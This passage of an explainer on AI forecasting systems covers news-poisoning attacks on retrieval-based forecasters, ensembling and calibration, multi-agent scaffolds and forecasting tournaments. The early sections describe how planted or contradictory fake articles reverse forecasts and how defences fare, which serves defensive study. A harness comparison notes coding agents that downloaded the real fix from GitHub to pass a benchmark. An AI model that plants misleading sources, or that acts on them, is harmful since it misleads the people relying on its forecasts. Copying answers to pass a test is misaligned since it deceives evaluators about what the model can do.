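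A user who checked the system's record would not notice the attack. On share prices, average accuracy went from 48% to 52%, which is within the noise. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the fake article pointed in the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed in the right one. The attacker had guessed the direction in advance and was right about half the time, so the two effects cancelled out.

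Zhang and Stadie tried two defences. In the first, a model reads every passage and removes those it classifies as fabricated. This cut the share of reversed forecasts from 74% to 23%, but the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and kept most real articles in which the attacker had altered one fact. The second defence splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each, and reports the median, so that one article can affect only one forecast. It cut reversals from 82% to 14%, but four versions of the attacker's story, told from different angles, raised the figure to 38%.

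Together, the defences kept reversals to about 11% or less when the attack used four articles, close to the 9% that occur when the undefended system is run again. Sixteen altered copies of a real article raised the figure to 18%. The combination needs 48 model calls per forecast, discards 39% of the genuine news and changes 29% of decisions on days without an attack, compared with 9% for a rerun. It also works only for someone who controls the archive, because the archive must be split into eight parts and nobody can do that with the open web.

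The exposure figures come from archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. On the open web a fake would be among far more real news, so 88% is probably too high for the real AIA Forecaster. Even in the archives, the fake turned up only 5% of the time on questions about price levels, where genuine reports were plentiful. Zhang and Stadie did not test live systems because they would have had to plant false financial news. But an attacker can publish more than once. With four differently framed versions of a story, a simple system's chance of finding at least one rose from 25% to 59%.

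### Advisers whose opponents can publish

The experiment did not cover diplomacy, so applying it to an AI adviser in a negotiation or a treaty dispute is extrapolation. There is reason to expect the problem to be worse there, because Zhang and Stadie's attacker had to guess the outcome, while a government often knows what it is about to do. If it plans to break a ceasefire, it can plant reports that its troops are withdrawing, and every forecast that relies on them will be wrong. In that case, the drop from 50% to 15% is a better guide than the unchanged average. Disputes over a remote border post or a closed facility also get little independent coverage, so there is less real news to counter a planted story.

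An opponent who only wants to cause confusion can publish two contradictory stories. Zhang and Stadie expected models that read both to become less certain, but the models still gave confident forecasts. One system forecast a 4.0% rise in Texas Instruments shares when a fake supply deal came first in its context and a 6.5% fall when a fake lawsuit came first.

The safest remedy is to restrict the adviser to sources that the opponent cannot write, such as a government's own inspectors and sensors, but this gives up some of the breadth that makes search useful. Zhang and Stadie suggest requiring confirmation from several independent sources, but have not tested this. For a government adviser, those sources would need separate owners, since a state can run many outlets. Questions about longer periods may need less protection, because the fake article reversed 54% of thirty-day share forecasts,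 compared with 72% of seven-day ones.

Zhang and Stadie also propose a rule that discounts events reported by only one source, so that the doubts the supervisor already records affect the answer. A negotiator could have the system make each forecast with and without the newest single-source claim, and call someone on the ground when the two forecasts differ.

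## Combining many answers into one

Zhang and Stadie took the median of eight forecasts to limit the damage from one false article, but builders usually combine forecasts to improve accuracy. A program that answers 0% or 100% at random has an expected Brier score of 0.5 whatever happens, because half of its answers are perfect and half are as wrong as possible. Averaging many such answers gives about 50%, which improves the score to 0.25. Alur and colleagues use this example to explain why AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system, runs ten times per question.

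### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

The expected Brier score is the sum of (f − p)², the forecaster's own error, and p(1 − p), the chance in the event itself. Combining forecasts can reduce only the first term.

Suppose a program makes N forecasts of each event, and the errors f − p vary around zero from question to question, all with the same variance s². Two forecasts of the same event often miss in the same direction, because they come from the same model or rely on the same news. Let r be the correlation between any two errors. At r = 1 all the forecasts miss by the same amount, and at r = 0 one miss is no guide to another. The variance of the average is the sum of an N-by-N table of covariances, divided by N². Each of the N entries on the diagonal is s², and each of the other N(N − 1) entries is rs². Therefore:

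variance of the average = (Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²) / N² = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

Averaging ten forecasts with r = 0.7 leaves 0.70 + 0.03, or 73%, of the variance of a single forecast. With r = 0.3, it leaves 37%. More forecasts shrink only the (1 − r)/N term, so a thousand forecasts with r = 0.7 would still leave 70%. After the first few, a builder gains more from finding forecasts that differ than from making more of them. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that every forecast makes on every question, such as hedging towards 50%.

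The score improves by less than these percentages because averaging doesn't reduce the randomness of the events. If that randomness contributes 0.10 to a Brier score and the forecaster's noise contributes 0.02, averaging ten forecasts with r = 0.3 cuts the noise by 63% but lowers the score only from 0.120 to 0.107, or about a tenth.

Alur and colleagues saw this pattern on their 1,610 market questions. The score improved sharply between one run and five, and only a little more by fifteen. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, a randomly chosen single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. Averaging ten independent runs of one program removes nine tenths of the variance between runs. If that lowered the score by 0.0042, removing all of the variance would lower it by about 0.0047, so even the mean of an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135. The rest of the score comes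 from chance in the events and from errors that all the runs share.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

One way to lower r is to combine models from different companies. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reported an early success with this approach. Its combination of several language models produced forecasts statistically indistinguishable from those of human forecasters, though the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

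Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

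Two models from the same developer were more alike, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. This limits what an ensemble can gain, since the most accurate models tend to fail together.

The 60% is a rate of agreement among wrong answers, so it cannot be used as r in the variance formula, although *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a correlation. It may also overstate the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two good models that both answer correctly will be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. The figure comes from exam questions rather than forecasts, so how closely two companies' models agree in their forecasting errors has to be measured separately.

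Builders of forecasting bots look for models that make different errors. Mantic, a British start-up, built an experimental ensemble of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and an open-weight model that it had trained further on forecasting. It kept Grok 4 and the open-weight model because their errors differed from the others'. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source entry in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, added Grok for the same reason. Changing only the prompt seems to help less. In two small, informal tests, Metaculus gave one model several personalities and saw little or no improvement.

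Other builders vary the information their systems use. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets that the big companies' public models cannot easily access. Another start-up, Preseen, is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which ones its forecasts should take into account.

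### When another member makes the average worse

The formula assumes that all the forecasts are equally good. If the second of two forecasters has a typical error x times as large as the first's, the plain average of the two beats the first alone only when x² + 2rx is less than 3. The second forecaster can therefore be up to 46% worse and still help when r = 0.3, but only up to 17% worse when r = 0.7.

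Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament for AI forecasters shows what happens beyond that limit. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it, so zero means a tie. The ten best bots together scored −0.26, a gap well within the noise. All 274 bots together scored −12.08, which means that on a typical question they gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did.

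Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the ten. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports similar results for the spring. The two best bots together beat the best one alone, teams of up to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. On yes-or-no questions the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and in a large team most members are mediocre, so the median is too. Their errors are probably also correlated, since more than 60 of the 173 spring entries were Metaculus's own bots, which all used the same prompt, though with different models.

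In the spring, Metaculus chose the ten best by their scores on questions that the professionals had not answered. The comparison was fair because the choice did not depend on its results. Anyone who wants to copy the method needs a similar track record for each candidate.

A weaker forecaster whose errors are different can still help if it gets less weight. On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 market questions, the market price scored 0.111 and AIA Forecaster 0.126 (lower is better), but a blend with two thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106. On the 76 easier ForecastBench questions from prediction markets, where AIA was already ahead, the same procedure gave the market a weight of only 14%, and the blend scored 0.079 against AIA's 0.075. The blends were scored on questions not used to fit the weights, so a slight loss like this is possible.

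### Giving each agent different evidence

A builder with only one model can make its forecasts differ by giving each copy a partly different set of documents. Li and colleagues tested this on 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with up to 30 documents per question. Their system runs three agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. All three read the half of the documents that best matches the question, and the system splits the rest among them. Each agent writes a forecast and its reasons, reads what the other two wrote, and forecasts again. The system then averages the final forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

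| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided evidence, two rounds | 0.178 |
| All evidence shared, two rounds | 0.193 |
| Divided evidence, three rounds | 0.196 |
| One plain call to the model | 0.201 |
| Divided evidence, one round, no discussion | 0.206 |
| Divided evidence, two rounds, agents exchange only probabilities | 0.211 |

Li and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent's error comes partly from the shared documents and partly from its private ones. With half the documents shared, the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.5, so by the variance formula averaging three forecasts leaves two thirds of the variance of a single forecast. The model does not account for each agent reading less when the evidence is divided, which may explain why divided evidence without discussion did slightly worse than a plain call. The private documents become useful when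 the agents explain their reasoning to one another, because a probability alone does not convey enough of it. By the third round the agents were mostly converging.

The size of the benefit is less certain than it looks in the table. When Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times, the average score was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. So 0.178 was a lucky run, and the advantage over shared evidence could be as small as 0.004. The evidence that discussion helps is stronger. Discussion improved the average score over three runs from 0.184 to 0.163 with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but Li and colleagues do not report a shared-evidence version of that test.

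The paper also reports a score of 0.247 for AIA Forecaster, barely better than always saying 50%. The version tested had to work from the same fixed documents and could not do its own searches, so the score is weak evidence of how well Bridgewater's own system performs.

### Asking a model to combine the forecasts

AIA's ten agents do not talk to one another, so their disagreements come out only at the end. Alur and colleagues tried several ways of combining the ten forecasts on the 498 ForecastBench questions:

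| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| A model reads all ten and writes a merged forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The three kinds of average performed almost equally well. Having a model merge the forecasts, as Halawi and colleagues' system did, was worse than any of them. Alur and colleagues read the merging model's explanations and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. Averaging works because the errors of different runs partly cancel, and a model that follows the most striking of ten runs' arguments brings back that run's error.

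A model used as a judge can also make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

AIA's supervisor searches only on the points in dispute, for example to check a claim or find out how often similar events happen. Its new forecast replaces the mean only when the supervisor is highly confident of the change.

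Searching gives the supervisor information that none of the agents had. Because an event either happens or doesn't, a combined forecast can beat those of all ten agents only if it is higher than the highest or lower than the lowest. The supervisor did this on 3.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% for the model that merged forecasts without searching.

The supervisor beat the plain mean by only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues give no margin of error for that difference. The two scores they report for a single run on these questions, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differ by more than that. The stronger finding is that a model asked simply to merge forecasts did worse than the mean.

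### Correcting forecasts that hedge

Averaging cannot remove the hedging that language models share. Platt scaling corrects it afterwards by converting the averaged probability into odds, raising the odds to a fixed power, and converting the result back into a probability.

A forecast of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 1.5 gives 8, so the new odds are 8 to 1 and the new probability is 8/9, or 0.89. The same steps turn 0.20 into 0.11 and leave 0.50 unchanged. This correction improves the Brier score if events forecast at 80% happen more than about 84% of the time, the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.89, and worsens it if they happen less often than that.

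Another reason to push an average away from 50% is that forecasters may have different information. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each finds evidence that justifies 80%. If they found the same evidence, the right combined answer is 80%. If they found independent evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%, although the average is still 80%. So the right power for the odds is 1 when all the forecasters have the same information, and N when N forecasters have none in common.

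Alur and colleagues used a power of √3, about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in a 2022 paper. Applied to the mean of ten forecasts, it improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That gain of 0.0064 is larger than the 0.0042 gained by averaging ten runs, and it requires no more model runs. Most of it came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, which can still move a good distance toward 0 or 1 and are usually on the right side of 50%.

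The best power varies with the questions and the forecaster. When Alur and colleagues fitted it to Halawi and colleagues' older questions, the score was 0.1104, better than with no correction but worse than with √3. The best power for AIA Forecaster would have been 2.27, but they didn't use it because that would have meant tuning the system to the test. They found that the best power for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 1.72. People therefore hedge too, and a fair comparison between people and machines has to correct both.

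Metaculus measured a larger gain for the bots in its early 2025 tournaments. Recalibration improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The bots in an open tournament were probably less well calibrated to begin with than Bridgewater's system.

Builders who compete on Metaculus have reason to be careful with the correction, because the site's logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Raising the odds to the power √3 turns a forecast of 0.95 into 0.994, which lowers the log score from −3.0 to −5.1 if the event does not happen. In Metaculus's survey of its autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize-winning bots kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum, and these bots tended to score higher than the other winners.

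## Dividing a task among several model calls

A scaffold can give each model call a different job, unlike an ensemble, in which every member does the same one. For example, one call might search, another calculate and a third check the result. Builders refer to each of these calls as an agent, and many expect several agents to do better than one.

### The agent loop

An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model makes a plan and outputs one action, such as a search or a command. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the session record and sends the record back to the model, which chooses what to do next. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or cost.

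Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, put the loop into three equations. At step t the model π picks an action a from the history h, the environment E returns an observation o, and the program adds both to the history:

aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

The history is the model's only memory of the session. If it outgrows the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), the program has to drop or summarise part of it.

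One of their tests, PlanCraft, uses the crafting rules of the game Minecraft. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moving the blocks onto the grid and crafting the wall.

### Kinds of team

In the most common kind of team, a lead agent splits the task, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their reports. Each sub-agent runs its own loop with its own history. In a pipeline, agents with fixed roles, such as planner, researcher and writer, work one after another, and each starts from what the previous one wrote. In a debate, several agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise.

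A proposer can also work with a critic, which reviews or rates its drafts. Before every action, Triframe, a scaffold from METR, makes one call to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals, then carries out only the highest-rated action. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested a reviewer on cases about banks' conduct rules, using four models and five harnesses. Across all models, the harness with the reviewer got 92.1% of cases right, while the worst harness, in which the model could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it, got 87.3%. One model's score rose from 82.1% to 93.6% depending on the harness, but the choice of harness made no difference for another.

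One reason to divide a task is to give each sub-agent its own context window. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated teams of agents with different context limits. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams beat a single agent by 0.302 on the paper's quality measure. At 128,000 tokens, their advantage was 0.007, and the single agent did better in 82% of model-problem pairs. Teams still helped on the largest problems, which had 100 sub-tasks.

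The main argument against dividing a task comes from information theory. Tran and Kiela (2026) set it out formally in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let C be everything a single agent has read and worked out, and let M be the messages that the members of a team pass on. If the team writes M from C alone, then M cannot contain more information about the right answer than C does. An ideal reasoner with C therefore does at least as well as one with only M, because it could write out M itself and answer from that.

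Real models are not ideal reasoners and often overlook things in long texts, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The proof also assumes that the team reads nothing new. Sub-agents that search different sources bring back information that a single agent may never have found, so the argument is weaker for research than for puzzles that include all the information needed to solve them.

### Which tasks gain

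Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. Besides a lead agent with sub-agents and a debate, they tested a hybrid of the two and a set of independent agents whose answers the program simply joined together, with no vote. These were the average success rates, with approximate figures worked out from reported percentage changes:

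| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Lead agent with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Crafting in PlanCraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

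Financial analysis gained the most because it splits into parts that agents can research at the same time, such as company filings, regulatory news and the effect on operations. Debate helped a little on web research (34.7%) and office work (66.4%). Performance on PlanCraft fell with every kind of team, because each step depends on the one before. For the diorite wall, the lead agent assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to craft, though only the third was needed. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, using several agents changed performance by −0.3%.

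Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The rule rests on a statistical interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which they downgraded to a "directional" pattern once they accounted for having only six benchmarks behind their 260 data points. Only the effect of the single agent's score survived, which mainly means that tasks one agent does well also go well for teams. The table also has exceptions in both directions. Debate improved results on the office tasks, where one agent scored 62.9%, while a lead agent did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34.4%.

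Later work also suggests that some tasks divide better than others. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that general-purpose multi-agent methods did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks and on building whole code repositories, while research and everyday tasks were easier to split into parts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, advises builders to keep to one agent until they can identify a stage of broad exploration where parallel work is clearly better.

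### The same budget for one agent

*Harness Engineering* cites Anthropic's estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A single agent that loses to such a system might do as well with the same number of tokens.

In the Google-led study, Kim, Gu and colleagues write that they matched the total reasoning tokens, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. The lead-agent system succeeded about as often as the single agent overall, with a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. On financial analysis, independent agents that never communicated gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for the lead-agent system. Much of the study's best result may therefore come from doing more research, and the rest from coordination.

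Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more strictly. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning towards an answer. The questions each required several linked facts, and the models were two versions of Gemini 2.5 and two open-weight models. The average shares of correct answers were:

| System | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
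|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Pipeline | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Sub-tasks in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles in parallel | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble with a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

In Tran and Kiela's tests, 100 tokens were too few for any system to reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the best average, though by 10,000 tokens its lead over debate was too small to distinguish from noise. Dividing a small budget left each agent in a team with too few tokens. The single agent usually used fewer tokens than the teams under the same cap, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the teams. Tran and Kiela could not count Gemini's thinking tokens exactly. None of the systems had tools, so the result is weak evidence about web research.

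They also replaced some of the words in the models' input text with random ones. With 30% of the words replaced, the single agent still did better than the pipeline. With 70% replaced, the pipeline did clearly better. Working in steps seems to help when a model has trouble telling relevant material from misleading material.

Several model calls can also go to an ensemble, in which one model answers the same question repeatedly and the majority answer is used. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a five-answer vote with teams designed by six programs that automatically build a team for each task. On hard science questions, software repair and web research, the vote was usually at least as accurate as the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The teams did much better only on very hard mathematics, and only with the two strongest models,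 GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the automatic designs were largely equivalent to voting, with some added steps.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then wrote a task designed to suit a team. Each problem contains a large table of share prices and several investors, and the answer is the investor who reached a profit target first or last. In the team they designed by hand, one model call turns the problem into a structured list, then ordinary code runs an extractor and a calculator for each investor and compares the results. This team beat both the vote and the automatic teams, except with the older GPT-4o. Because they built the task and the team to fit each other, the result shows that a well-planned division can work, but not how often real tasks can be divided this neatly.

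Some evidence suggests that organising model calls into a team can help beyond the effect of the extra calls. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied data analysis, where GPT-5.5 gained more than any other model from a planner that directs specialists. The team made 4 to 16 times as many model calls as a single agent. In a control experiment, the harness rejected a single agent's answer until it had made as many calls as the team, and the extra calls did not account for the gain. The planner asked for specific evidence that GPT-5.5 did not look for on its own, even when it had calls to spare. Models that already investigated thoroughly changed little in a team. However, the control matched only the number of calls, and calls can differ a good deal in length.

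### Commercial scaffolds and plain ones

Coding tools offer a good test of how much elaborate engineering adds, because companies invest heavily in them and plain alternatives exist. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial scaffolds with METR's own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a bare agent loop, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5 for both.

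Neither commercial scaffold did significantly better than the one METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled the data to test for chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget hardly changed its result. One explanation is that companies design these products to work with a person, while METR's tasks have no user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more. METR also thought that its versions of the two products could be improved, and that a model trained specially for Codex might do better in it.

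Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that earlier comparisons had lacked. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in an open-source product called OpenCode, and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and nothing else. They then repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary by themselves. These are some of the results on 45 hard software repairs, with repeated runs separated by commas:

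| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

No harness was consistently best. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 repairs, most differences between harnesses were within 5 points. The larger gaps depended on the model. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard repairs, but trailed by 9 with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, apparently because it did not continue replies cut off at a length limit. Costs differed more, by up to three or four times for the same model. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs because the model had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts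 with web access.

Other comparisons find much larger gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one coding benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) reports that one model's score on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, varied by up to 28 points across three scaffolds. Most published gaps come from single runs, and Liu and Han point out that ten identical runs on a coding benchmark can differ by as much as 6 points, though that is too little to explain a gap of 28.

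Faulty or ill-fitting scaffolds probably explain many of the large gaps in scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% when only minimal code connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% when the connection was complete. Astra's weak scores on ARC-AGI-3 also came from a harness that dropped part of its reasoning. When scaffolds work properly, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent's score on software repair rose from 52.8% to 76.8% when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three scaffolds with Opus 4 or 4.5 all scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

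The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven harnesses, found that stronger models varied less between harnesses by one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but the relationship disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). In *SciWorkBench* (2026), the best combination of harness and model differed by field. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol led in biology, Claude Code with Opus 5 in chemistry and materials, and Claude Code with the Chinese model Qwen3.8-Max in physics.

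### The wording of the prompt

The easiest change to make to a system is to reword the question. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps in forecasting. The study gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of the other 37 prompts added one idea, such as reasoning step by step, starting from how often similar events happen, considering reasons for and against, or promising the model a tip. The models had no access to news.

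In the preregistered main analysis, no prompt was significantly better than the control. The best one asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, and improved the Brier score by 0.014. Two prompts made forecasts significantly worse. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from an initial probability and updates it on evidence, worsened the score by 0.030, and a prompt called Propose-Evaluate-Select worsened it by 0.033. Both moved forecasts further from 50%, and without new evidence the extra confidence was probably unjustified.

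A simpler analysis found small gains for three prompts, two of which asked about the frequency of similar events. Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the promising prompts, added others from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt generators and from earlier research, and included two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly beat the control. The only clear effect was that a prompt written by superforecasters made the models' forecasts worse by 0.023.

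None of the 55 prompt wordings reliably helped, and three made the results worse. Small gains are still possible, because each estimate had a margin of error of about 0.011 either way, which is larger than the gain Alur and colleagues got from correcting hedged forecasts. One wording, lightly adapted from the prompt in Halawi and colleagues' forecasting system, scored 0.003 worse than the plain request, so the prompt's wording probably contributed little to that system's gain.

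## Forecasting systems tested against people and markets

When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, its benchmark for AI forecasters, it said the scores resist contamination because an agent cannot look up the result of an event that has not happened. A coding agent with web access, by contrast, can sometimes download the answer to its test. Events also determine which forecasts were right, so nobody has to grade the answers, and professional forecasters can answer the same questions on the same day. For some questions, the forecasts can also be compared with a market price.

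### The AIA backtest

The fullest comparison of one system with people, markets and a single model is Alur and colleagues' backtest of AIA Forecaster. It is not a live test, but the researchers checked it for leaks. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | 498 ForecastBench questions | 1,610 market questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.1076 | 0.1258 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 | not tested |
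| o3, the best single model | 0.1221 | 0.1324 |
| Members of the public (median) | 0.1451 | not tested |
| Market price | not available | 0.1106 |

AIA's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters is too small to distinguish from chance, and Alur and colleagues claim only a tie. The human score is the median of about eight people per question, and of only three on some questions.

AIA beat o3 by 0.0145 on the ForecastBench questions, and nearly half of that gain probably came from Platt scaling, the correction for hedging. On the market questions, AIA beat o3 by only 0.0066, and the market price beat AIA by more than twice that margin.

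Alur and colleagues meant the market questions to be harder and more useful to policymakers. They left out sports, weather and thinly traded markets. The 1,610 forecasts come from 322 markets at five dates each, so they cover far fewer independent events. Even so, the system that tied with a handful of superforecasters on easier questions clearly lost to active traders on these.

### Bots against professionals

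Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots and has asked ten professional forecasters ("Pros") to answer some of the same questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026 the Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions, including one on how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, then scores the teams head to head. A negative score means the Pros did better.

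| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. For a year the bots showed no clear improvement. Then, between mid-2025 and early 2026, they closed almost the whole gap, but the series has no comparison from within that period.

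The Pros have never lost, but in the last two seasons their lead was not statistically significant. The p-value of 0.935 means that two equally good teams would finish at least this far apart about 94% of the time. That does not prove the teams are equal. The interval for spring still included a lead of nearly five points for the Pros, and the change from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784).

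Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring. Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten. The bots therefore seem to gain more than the Pros from being combined. The best spring bot scored −4.51 alone, while the bot team scored −1.25.

In the spring, the bot team trailed the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but led on numeric questions (+3.47). There were only 21 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so this pattern may not last. The Pros did better on 64% of all questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which brought the averages close together.

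### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winner in less than 150 hours. He spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

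An AI won the Cup in the same summer that the Pros finished narrowly ahead of the bots, but the human opponents were different. Anyone can enter the Cup, and entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. One of Metaculus' own simple bots, which runs Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search, placed 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, soon after the ten best bots had trailed the Pros by 20 points. Only 51 entrants had forecast more than three quarters of the questions. The bot also placed 37th among them, so everyone who beat it was in that group, and most of the entrants it beat had answered fewer questions.

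The scoring also differs. The Cup rewards entrants who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can update every forecast whenever the news changes. The comparison with the Pros uses each forecaster's probability at a single moment. Luck also matters more in the Cup, because it picks one winner from hundreds of entrants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the spring Cup had about fifty questions, and Preseen's AI came third behind two humans. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen called such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

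The results of the two contests are consistent if the best bots now forecast about as well as a team of professionals and better than most people who enter open competitions.

### Has AI reached parity with superforecasters?

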